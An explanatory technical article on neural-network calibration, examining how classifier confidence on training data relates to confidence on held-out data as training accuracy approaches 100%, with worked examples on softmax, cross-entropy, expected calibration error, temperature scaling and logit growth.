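# Training confidence as a guide to validation confidence when a classifier nears perfect training accuracy

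## What are confidence and calibration, and why compare training data with held-out data?

A neural network classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of animal for photographs or topics for news articles. With each prediction it outputs a probability, called its confidence, which users would like to read as the chance that the prediction is right. Engineers fit the network to labelled examples, called the training data. Large networks often learn to classify nearly all of these examples correctly, and their confidence on them then approaches 100%. On held-out data, which is not used in the fitting, accuracy stays lower, sometimes much lower, and confidence may or may not be lower too.

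Confidence matters because people act on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that uses a network to detect pedestrians. When the network's confidence about whether the road is clear is low, the car should rely more on its other sensors. This only works if the network's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong.

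### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with three classes receives a photograph and produces logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts "cat", the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is 0.665. Doubling all three logits would raise that confidence to 0.867 without changing the prediction, so confidence can change considerably while accuracy stays the same.

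Softmax outputs are positive and sum to one for any logits, so they always form a probability distribution. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that this does not make them the true probabilities of the classes.

True-class confidence is the probability on the correct class, whether or not the network predicts that class. If the photograph shows a cat, confidence and true-class confidence are both 0.665. If it shows a dog, confidence is still 0.665 but true-class confidence is 0.245. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) show in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that the ratio of true-class confidence to confidence is 1 for a correct prediction and below 1 for an error. A true-class confidence above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction, since no other class can match it. With K classes, a true-class confidence below 1/K guarantees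 an error. Between those limits, the prediction can be right or wrong. For example, with three classes, a true-class confidence of 0.40 gives a correct prediction if the other probabilities are 0.35 and 0.25, but an error if they are 0.50 and 0.10.

The margin measures the same thing in logits, as the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. It is 2 − 1 = 1 if the photograph shows a cat and 1 − 2 = −1 if the photograph shows a dog. A positive margin means the prediction is correct.

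When a network classifies every training example correctly, its true-class confidence and predicted-class confidence are equal on the training set. Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, plot the averages of both during training and find that they merge as training accuracy approaches 100%. This is convenient because training acts on true-class confidence, while someone using the finished network has no labels and sees only predicted-class confidence.

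### Why the loss stays positive after the prediction is right

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. The standard choice for classification is cross-entropy, also known as negative log-likelihood. For one example it is

loss = −ln(true-class confidence)

For the cat photograph this gives −ln 0.665 = 0.408. The prediction is already right, so accuracy on this example has nothing left to gain, but the loss does. With doubled logits it falls to 0.143. With logits five times their original size, confidence reaches 0.993 and the loss 0.007, and no finite logits bring it to zero. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, put the difference in terms of minima: classification error bottoms out as soon as the correct class has a higher probability than every other class,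 whereas cross-entropy bottoms out only when that probability is 1. (Other loss functions treat examples that are already right differently.)

By the same formula, an average training loss of L implies an average true-class confidence of at least exp(−L). If the training log records a loss of 0.01, the average true-class confidence on the training data is therefore at least 0.99.

Averaged over the whole population of possible inputs, cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. For example, if a network cannot tell apart a large batch of blurry photographs, 70% of them cats and 30% dogs, answering "cat" with probability 0.70 gives an average loss of 0.611, while answering with probability 0.99 gives 1.389. But a training set normally contains each photograph once, with one label. A network flexible enough to treat every photograph separately therefore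 gets its lowest training loss by putting a probability of 1 on each label, including the labels of the blurry photographs.

### Fitting the training data and learning something that carries over

Practitioners divide their labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to fit the network's weights and the validation set to make choices such as the learning rate or when to stop training. They keep the test set for the final evaluation, because choosing the best of many networks by validation score partly selects for luck on that set. Held-out data means the validation and test sets together. Guo and colleagues divide CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, into 45,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test images.

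A user cares about how the network does on examples that nobody has collected yet. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, define generalisation error as the expected loss on a random future example and estimate it from a sample, the held-out test set. Training data cannot replace that sample. The notes compare a straight-line model with a constant one, which can never beat the line on the training data, even if those data are pure noise.

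A training set is fitted when the network classifies every example in it correctly. According to *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), it is standard practice to keep training past zero training error, towards zero loss.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that fitting a training set proves little on its own. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained ordinary networks on the data. The networks fitted the labels even though the labels had no relation to the images. The table shows two of their architectures, trained without data augmentation or weight decay (two common ways to limit overfitting). Inception is a convolutional network, a type designed for images, and the perceptron is a simpler network with three hidden layers.

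| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Perceptron | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Perceptron | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Training accuracy is the same in every row, while test accuracy ranges from useful to worthless. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this troubled theorists. If networks could effectively represent only simple functions, they should have had a high training error on random labels, but they did not.

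Zhang and colleagues report that the perceptrons reached zero training loss on the random labels. Zero cross-entropy means a confidence of 1 in the assigned label, so these networks had almost full confidence in random labels while performing no better than chance on new images. A network can therefore have high training confidence without having learned anything that generalizes.

### Calibration, overconfidence and underconfidence

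A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level. In symbols, with Ŷ the predicted class, Y the correct class and P̂ the confidence, perfect calibration requires

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

Overconfidence is the amount by which a classifier's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy on the same data. If mean confidence is lower than accuracy, the classifier is underconfident. Because these measures are averages, they can hide differences across confidence levels. One model can be overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

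The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups n predictions into M bins by confidence, compares mean confidence with accuracy inside each bin Bₘ, and averages the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a three-class network makes ten predictions, and we sort them into two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for confidence above 0.5. The lower bin holds four predictions, with confidences 0.36, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.44, and two of them are correct. The upper bin holds six, with confidences 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98, and four of them are correct.

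| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Absolute difference | Weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.667 | 0.233 | 0.14 |

The ECE is 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18. Over all ten predictions, mean confidence is 0.70 and accuracy 0.60, so overconfidence is only 0.10. The two figures differ because the lower bin is underconfident and the upper one overconfident: ECE adds the two errors, while the overall average lets them partly cancel. ECE also carries no sign, and 0.18 could equally describe a classifier that is too cautious throughout. For two-class problems, *V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which here would correspond to the 0.14 and the 0.04. (Ten predictions are far too few for a real estimate, and the choice of bins affects the result.)

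When a network classifies every training example correctly, accuracy is 1 in every occupied bin. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence is impossible on the training set and ECE equals 1 minus mean confidence. A network with a mean training confidence of 0.995 therefore has a training ECE of 0.005. A network that had memorised random labels would have the same ECE at the same mean confidence, so the low value is not evidence of good calibration beyond the training set.

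On held-out data, a model's confidence can be higher or lower than its accuracy. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer ResNet, a widely used type of image network, on CIFAR-100, a version of the image collection with 100 classes. Its confidence was well above its accuracy, with an ECE of 16.5%. Overconfidence came to be seen as typical of neural networks, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the newer image models they tested were underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%.

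Temperature scaling corrects miscalibration after training by dividing all logits by a single temperature T, so that confidence becomes maxₖ softmax(z/T)ₖ. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, without changing the predicted class. The practitioner chooses the T that minimizes cross-entropy on the validation set.

Setting T = 2 lowers the confidence for the cat photograph from 0.665 to 0.506. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) gives temperatures of 2 to 2.5 as typical for networks trained with cross-entropy, which are almost perfectly calibrated on their training data and generally overconfident on validation data. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's from 9.4% to 1.6%.

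### The practical question

Finding T requires labelled examples that the network has not trained on, and these are scarce in some fields, such as medicine. Confidence on new inputs can be measured without labels by running the network, but labels are needed to check whether it matches accuracy. Training confidence takes even less computation to obtain, because each training step already computes the probabilities to evaluate the loss, and the training examples already have labels.

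Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, give a simple way to see what is at stake:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The inequality holds for any two numbers, but it separates what we can measure on the training set from what we can't. Late in training, when the model fits the training set with confidence close to 1, training ECE is close to zero. Nearly all the calibration error on new data then comes from the difference in ECE between the two sets, which we can't compute from training data alone. Training and validation confidence could still be indirectly linked. Ghosh and colleagues look for such a link because they want to control validation confidence, but training directly controls only confidence on training examples. Training confidence is available at every step without extra labelling, so how much can we infer from it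 about confidence on unseen data?

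## What happens to the two confidences as training accuracy approaches 100%?

Most published calibration figures describe a finished network. Researchers have to measure the same network repeatedly during training to see when its confidence on training data and its confidence on held-out data diverge. They count time in epochs, which are full passes through the training set, or in batches, which are the small groups of examples used for each update of the weights. The learning rate sets how far an update moves the weights. Many schedules cut it sharply at a few fixed epochs, and these cuts visibly affect calibration.

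### Test loss can rise while test error falls

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a technique that skips randomly chosen layers during training, and divided the learning rate by 10 at epochs 250 and 375. Test error and test loss (the cross-entropy on test images) both dropped at epoch 250. For the rest of training, the network overfitted in terms of loss, while test error fell further, from 29% to 27%. The finished network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.7%.

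Cross-entropy loss and error can move in opposite directions because error counts only wrong predictions, while the loss depends on the probability assigned to the correct class. The following example uses the error rates from this run and invented confidences. At first, the network classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly. It assigns the correct class a probability of 0.85 on each of those images and 0.20 on each of the other 29, so the average loss is 0.58. Later, it classifies 73 correctly and assigns the correct class a probability of 0.97 on each of those, but only 0.03 on each of the remaining 27. It makes two fewer mistakes, but the average loss rises to 0.97.

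Guo and colleagues concluded that large networks overfit in their probabilities rather than in their classifications. But their curves are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show which images raised the loss.

### The rise comes from misclassified images

To find those images, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by 10 after epochs 150 and 250. At each epoch they computed the average loss separately for images the network classified correctly and images it got wrong.

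Training loss fell more or less throughout for both correctly classified and misclassified images. Test loss rose markedly after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 150, and test ECE rose too. The whole increase in test loss came from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling.

Part of the rise in average loss on misclassified test images could come from a change in which images are in that group. As test error falls, the easier images leave the group, which raises its average loss even if the loss on each remaining image stays the same. But an image that moves from wrong to right lowers the loss over the whole test set, and that loss went up. So the network must have been putting less and less probability on the correct class of images it got wrong. Mukhoti and colleagues also measured the entropy of the outputs, which is high when the probability is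 spread evenly over the classes and low when one class has nearly all of it. Entropy fell on misclassified test images as well as on correct ones, so the network became more confident in its wrong answers.

For this run, the paper gives test results at epochs 151 (best validation ECE), 153 (best validation loss) and 344 (best validation error), and at the end of training.

| Epoch | Test error | Test ECE | ECE divided by error |
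|---|---|---|---|
| 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% | 0.23 |
| 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% | 0.34 |
| 344 | 5.00% | 4.46% | 0.89 |
| 350 | 4.95% | 4.35% | 0.88 |

Validation ECE was lowest one epoch after the cut. Over the next 199 epochs, the network's test errors fell by about a third, while its test ECE grew to more than two and a half times its earlier value. The last column matters because a network with a confidence of 1 on every test image would have an ECE equal to its error rate. By epoch 344, this network's test ECE had risen most of the way to its error rate.

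Mukhoti and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 trained this way gave 95.93% of test images a confidence of at least 0.99, and that 96.72% of those predictions were correct. The rest were about 315 confident mistakes, out of roughly 495 mistakes on the 10,000 test images. In one of the paper's examples, the network labelled a car as a truck with a confidence of 0.9999. For each confident mistake, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.01, so the loss is at least 4.6. Together, these mistakes make up about 3% of the test set and at least a third of the final test loss of 0.41.

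For the training set, the paper shows how confidence was distributed at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 350, in 25 bins. The images gradually collected in the top bin, which covers confidences from 0.96 to 1. By epoch 300 the network classified every training image correctly, and by epoch 350 still more of them had moved into the top bin. (Why training keeps doing this is the subject of the next section.)

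Test ECE started to rise around epoch 150, and training accuracy reached 100% at some point between then and epoch 300. Overconfidence on held-out data was therefore already growing before the network had fit the whole training set. In this run, anyone using 100% training accuracy as the warning sign would probably have noticed the problem late.

### A run without cuts in the learning rate

In both of these runs, the trouble began right after a learning-rate cut, but a run by Carrell and colleagues suggests that it can also occur without one. They trained a small vision transformer, an image network that works on patches of the picture, at a constant learning rate.

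Carrell and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million synthetic images sampled from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 and labeled by another network. They kept only two classes, cars and trucks, and trained on 10,000 images for 100 epochs without data augmentation so that the network could easily fit its training set. They measured error and ECE on both training and test data, and examined three points more closely.

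| Batch | Error | ECE | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 608 | test error still high | low on both sets | well calibrated |
| 992 | falling on both sets | falling on training data, rising on test data | mostly at 0.9 or above |
| 4032 | near zero on training data | near zero on training data, close to test error on test data | mostly in the top bin |

Before about batch 1000, ECE was below 5% on both sets even though test error was above 20%, because the network's confidence was low enough to match its accuracy. After that, test error kept falling but calibration on test images got worse. By the end, test ECE had almost reached test error. Carrell and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may come from the finite length of training, a learning rate that never reached zero, and the effect of binning.

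They also trained the same kind of network on new images in every epoch, a million in total. Its training ECE also went to zero, but so did its test ECE. The two networks had similar test ECE until about batch 500, and only the one that reused its 10,000 images became overconfident. This comparison is more informative than the single run because it separates the effect of long training from the effect of repeating the same examples.

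In Carrell and colleagues' run, training ECE was low from early on and then shrank, but this doesn't always happen. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) tracked ECE on CIFAR-10 in a much smaller network, with two hidden layers of 200 units. Training ECE started small, rose in the middle of training and then fell, approaching zero once the network classified all training examples correctly. The same happened with several optimizers, the algorithms that turn the loss into weight updates.

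Test ECE did not reliably fall with training ECE, and in some runs it rose while training ECE fell. The clearest case was Muon, a recent optimizer that evens out the size of updates in different directions. It produced unusually large margins on the training data, and training ECE fell nearly to zero while test ECE stayed high. So test ECE can differ considerably between optimizers even when training ECE is low late in training.

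### Recent networks and an early optimum

The newest of these studies, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of models. It plots training error, validation error and validation ECE for three of them: a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the vision transformer ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, and the language model Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Xie and colleagues trained the ResNet from random weights. They fine-tuned the other two, which means they took models already trained on large datasets and continued training them on the new task.

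In all three models, validation ECE reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little. The ResNet's ECE was lowest at epoch 60 of 200 and ended at 3.36% on average over three runs, with an accuracy of 94.57%. The vision transformer ended with an ECE of 9.56% and an accuracy of 87.61%, and Llama3-8B ended with an ECE of 17.24% and an accuracy of 81.31%.

Xie and colleagues report results for two language models on SciQ, another set of science questions, at an early and a late point in fine-tuning. Between those points, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.00% to 93.40% and its ECE from 2.82% to 6.33%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose more, from 95.30% to 96.70%, and its ECE rose less, from 2.37% to 3.14%.

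An earlier checkpoint is not always better calibrated. Xie and colleagues compare the ResNet at epochs 40, 60 and 200, and epoch 40 had the highest ECE and the lowest accuracy. Many images still had low confidence then, but the network's internal features did not yet separate the classes well. At epoch 60 the features formed clearer clusters, and the low-confidence images lay near the borders between them. At epoch 200 the clusters were compact and the low-confidence images had almost disappeared.

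To follow those images over time, Xie and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 images into a certain and an uncertain group, using the confidence of the network at epoch 60. The certain group stayed at high confidence throughout. The confidence of the uncertain group climbed until it was close to that of the certain group. The paper describes these only as CIFAR-10 samples, which leaves open whether they are training or held-out images. On training images the climb would be unsurprising, since training acts on them directly. On held-out images it would mean that the network had lost a useful warning. (Xie and colleagues use the early network to restrain confidence later on, a remedy that a later section takes up.)

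*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) tracks the average confidence of the 100 highest-confidence points and the 100 lowest-confidence points while a network trains on CIFAR-100. It also measures how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones within each group. This ranking improved throughout training for the low-confidence points but got worse after a certain stage for the high-confidence points. Ranking is different from calibration, because a network can be far too confident overall and still give its mistakes slightly less confidence than its correct answers. But the result suggests that late training affects easy and hard images differently, and that an average over all of them can hide this.

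### What the runs share

In every run with large cuts in the learning rate, held-out calibration began to worsen at or just after the first cut. The first cut came at epoch 250 for Guo and colleagues and at epoch 150 for Mukhoti and colleagues. Xie and colleagues divided the learning rate of their ResNet by 5 at epochs 60, 120 and 160, and their best epoch was 60, the same as the first cut. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image collection, they made the first cut at epoch 40 and also selected their early network from that epoch. Someone training a ResNet on a different schedule should therefore expect a different best epoch. Calibration also begins to worsen when the learning rate is constant, as in Carrell and colleagues' run, or falls smoothly, as for the vision transformer of Xie and colleagues, but no single epoch marks the change.

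Across the runs, accuracy on held-out data was also a poor guide to calibration late in training. It rose or stayed level while ECE got worse.

None of the four main studies plots mean confidence on training data alongside mean confidence on held-out data. They plot loss, error, ECE or entropy instead. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (Kallel, Tölle and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a plot of mean confidence on validation data. The plot is for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs as a baseline for the paper's own method. The network's confidence levelled off within some tens of epochs, the first few percent of the run. Its validation loss and ECE were best early and then worsened.

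For the other studies, we can calculate limits on mean confidence. It can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, because overconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel underconfidence in another when ECE is calculated. Mean confidence is therefore at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the network is overconfident in every bin.

| Network and data | Held-out accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
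|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | about 73% | 12.7% | about 86% |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 9.2% | 85.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 87.6% | 9.6% | 97.2% |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 3.4% | 97.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 81.3% | 17.2% | 98.6% |
| Mukhoti and colleagues, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 4.4% | 99.4% |

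The same arithmetic roughly shows how test confidence changed during training for the last network in the table. At epoch 151, its mean confidence on test images was at most 94.4%. At the end of training it was at least 95.4%, since almost 96% of the images had a confidence of 0.99 or more, and it could have been as high as 99.4%. So test confidence rose along with training confidence, probably by more than the 2.4 points that accuracy gained.

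*On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) argues that if training continues after a network has reached 100% training accuracy, its confidence eventually reaches 100% on both training and test data, because the logits can keep growing. At that limit, overconfidence would come mostly from the lower test accuracy. Llama3-8B and the networks on CIFAR-10 may have ended training close to this limit, but the two ResNets on CIFAR-100 ended with mean confidence on test images at least 14 percentage points below 100%.

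## Why does training keep raising confidence once every training example is right?

An optimizer adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and stops only where the slope is zero. With cross-entropy, the slope shrinks as confidence rises but never reaches zero, so the optimizer keeps raising confidence a little further.

### A slope that never reaches zero

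With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. The true-class confidence p and the loss are then functions of the margin m alone:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

loss = −ln p = ln(1 + e^(−m))

Differentiating the loss gives its slope with respect to the margin:

d(loss)/dm = −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = −(1 − p)

At a confidence of 0.9 the slope of the loss is −0.1, and at 0.999 it is −0.001. With more classes, the slope with respect to the correct logit is −(1 − p), and the slope with respect to any other logit is that class's probability. Training therefore raises the correct logit and lowers the others, by smaller and smaller amounts.

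Multiplying all logits by a constant above 1 scales every margin by the same factor. The table shows the effect of doubling the logits for two images in a two-class problem, one that the network classifies correctly and one that it gets wrong.

| Image | Scale of logits | Margin | Confidence | True-class confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | original | 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
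| Correct | doubled | 4 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Wrong | original | −2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 2.127 |
| Wrong | doubled | −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |

Doubling the logits lowers the loss by 0.109 on the correctly classified image and raises it by 1.891 on the misclassified one. Suppose a training set has nine images like the correctly classified one and one like the misclassified one. Doubling the logits would raise the average loss from 0.327 to 0.418. The best multiplier is about 1.10, which gives every image a confidence of 0.90, equal to the training accuracy. In this simple case, one training error is enough to keep the network calibrated on its training data.

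If the network then learns to classify the tenth image correctly, every increase in the multiplier lowers the loss, so there is no longer a best multiplier. The same holds for any number of classes. When every margin is positive, the correct logit for each image is above all the others, and a larger multiplier widens each of those differences.

Training errors also limit confidence less and less as they become rarer. With one error in 100 images of this kind, the best multiplier gives a confidence of 0.99, which is already too high if the network gets 10% of new images wrong. This is consistent with the run by Mukhoti and colleagues, in which test calibration began to worsen before the network had fitted its whole training set.

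### Margins grow with the logarithm of training time

When p is close to 1, 1 − p is almost equal to e^(−m), so each step adds an amount proportional to e^(−m) to the margin m. The margin therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If a classifier needs 1,000 steps to reach a confidence of 0.99, it needs about 10,000 to reach 0.999 and 100,000 to reach 0.9999.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear classifiers. They assumed that the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, and that the learning rate is small and fixed. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

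w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than ln ln t for the rest. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t. A second theorem extends the result to cross-entropy with any number of classes.

The theorem also explains how validation error can fall while validation loss rises. The direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ very slowly, so predictions on new data can keep improving long after training error has reached zero. But if ŵ misclassifies even one validation example, that example's margin becomes more negative as the weights grow, and the validation loss increases at least in proportion to ln t.

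The theorem doesn't cover deep networks whose layers all train at once, so Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, with a constant learning rate and no regularization. The norm in the table is the overall size of its last layer's weights.

| Epoch | Norm | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
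| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 2000 | 25.9 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4000 | 27.5 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The last layer's norm grew by 6.7 while the number of epochs rose eightfold, and by another 7.2 while the number of epochs rose tenfold, which is close to logarithmic growth. Over that last tenfold increase, the training loss fell by a factor of almost 70, whereas a 1/t decline would have reduced it by a factor of 10. The linear theory therefore describes the growth of the last layer's norm well but underestimates how fast the whole network gained confidence.

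Soudry and colleagues argue that rising validation loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and they advise using validation error to decide when to stop training. That is reasonable if you only need the predicted class, but the model is getting worse for anyone who relies on its probabilities, because the loss rises as the model becomes more confident in its wrong predictions.

### Scaling takes over the updates

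Enlarging a deep network's weights can scale up its logits. In a network with L layers of weights, ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero) and no added constants, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies every logit by c^L. With three layers, making every weight 1% larger makes the logits about 3% larger and leaves all predictions the same. Many modern networks don't scale this way when all their weights are enlarged, but enlarging only the last layer's weights usually still scales up the logits without changing the predictions.

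Mukhoti and colleagues called this scaling of the weights "weight magnification" and proposed it as a cause of overconfidence. In their ResNet-50, the last layer's weights became larger under cross-entropy than under focal loss between epochs 150 and 250, while calibration worsened. The timing is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the training went into scaling the weights.

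Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, measured how much of each update only scales the logits. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 113, using 40% of all possible pairs and no weight decay. They compared each update's direction with the pure scaling direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the similarity rose to as much as 0.9 in the output layers. At that level, scaling makes up 81% of the squared length of an update. The pattern also appeared in networks with added constants and in a one-layer transformer.

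These tasks are known for grokking, in which a network fits its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data. To test whether scaling causes the delay, Prieto and colleagues built an optimizer that removes the part of the gradient pointing along the current weights. Networks trained with it generalized to new pairs without the usual delay. Scaling was therefore unnecessary for generalization in these tasks and even delayed it.

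The same optimizer made less difference on standard image datasets. A ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 62.7% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 69.3% to 69.0% on ImageNet. The paper reports no calibration figures for these networks, so it doesn't show whether removing the scaling would also prevent overconfidence.

Large weights and large logits normally occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects later learning. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the two in small networks trained on modular addition with cross-entropy by fixing the overall size of the weights and dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Raising the weight size by 15% made the networks take 3.4 times as long to generalize. Restoring the original logit scale while keeping the larger weights removed 83% of this delay for one modulus and 89% for another.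 The time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. This suggests recording the logits themselves, because weight size is only an indirect measure of what happens late in training.

### Rounding interrupts the growth

In exact arithmetic, confidence approaches 1 without ever reaching it, but computers round. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than 2^(−23), or about 0.00000012, to 1 gives exactly 1. Dividing the softmax denominator by the exponential of the correct logit gives 1 plus a small contribution from the other classes. Once that contribution is small enough, rounding removes it. Confidence is then exactly 1, and the loss and its slope with respect to the correct logit are exactly 0.

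Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. In their networks, test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, which happened earlier with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. When they set the same slopes to zero in a network that was still improving, it stopped learning too.

The 32-bit limit corresponds to a margin of about 16 and the 64-bit limit to a margin of about 36. Under logarithmic growth, going from the first to the second would take 2^29, or roughly 540 million, times as many steps. But van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that reached both limits within a million updates. The network had no batch normalization, which normally keeps internal values in a stable range. Without it, the connections that skip layers make those values grow exponentially with depth. Higher precision therefore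 only postpones collapse, and logits in a deep network can grow far faster than the linear theory predicts.

The weights can keep growing even after collapse. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grokking or Glitching?* that collapse removes only the slope for the correct logit. The slopes for the other logits survive, because a computer can store 0.00000001 on its own even though it loses that number when adding it to 1. The slopes over all classes then no longer add up to zero, as they did before collapse, and the average of the class weights starts to drift. The drift changes the features that enter the last layer, which speeds up the drift, and both grow exponentially.

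This led to sudden jumps in the training loss when training with Adam, an optimizer that takes larger steps after a long period of small gradients. Computing just the loss in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the jumps, and so did adjusting the slopes so that they again added up to zero. These experiments are good evidence that rounding caused the jumps.

The effect depends on the network. The jumps didn't occur with ResNet-18, where the probability left on the wrong classes shrank too quickly for the drift to build up, but they occurred in all 20 CIFAR-10 runs with four other architectures. In a language model with 110 million parameters, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (pieces of text) in each training step had a loss of exactly zero, and these came from highly predictable text such as "example.org". With 64-bit arithmetic, this model's average logit reached 498 after 100,000 steps, compared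 with 183 without it, so rounding can't be the only reason for fast logit growth.

Logits can also grow exponentially without confidence growing exponentially. For any given input, the drift in the average class weights adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. For example, logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Margins therefore track rising confidence better than the size of the raw logits does.

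### The same scaling raises confidence on new data

Held-out examples pass through the same weights, so their logits grow too. If all logits grow by the same factor, confidence rises on every held-out example with a single top class, whether or not that class is correct. For the misclassified image in the first table, confidence rises from 0.881 to 0.982, while true-class confidence falls from 0.119 to 0.018.

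A training image with a margin of −2 would produce a slope of −0.881, more than seven times as steep as the slope for the correctly classified image with a margin of 2, so training would push hard to correct the mistake. A held-out image has no such influence because its label isn't used in training. Its margin improves only if changes made for the training images also happen to raise it.

Morosini and colleagues warn that monitoring confidence without labels can mislead, because one can record only the predicted margin, which is the difference between the two largest logits. When a prediction is wrong, this margin can grow while the true margin becomes more negative, so the model can appear to improve while becoming more confident in its mistake.

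In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) show that if gradient descent trains a linear two-class model forever, the test loss goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. They assume that the labels are noisy, so no classifier can be right about all new data, and that the model has at least as many weights as training examples, so it can still fit its training set perfectly.

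They measure calibration error as the average squared difference between the predicted and the true probability for each input, which is a stricter test than ECE. The error can't vanish because the predictions all go to 0 or 1. If the true probability of a class is 0.7, a prediction of 1 leaves a squared error of 0.09 however long training continues. When training stops at the right time, by contrast, the calibration error approaches zero as the number of training examples grows. (The right time in the proof depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice.)

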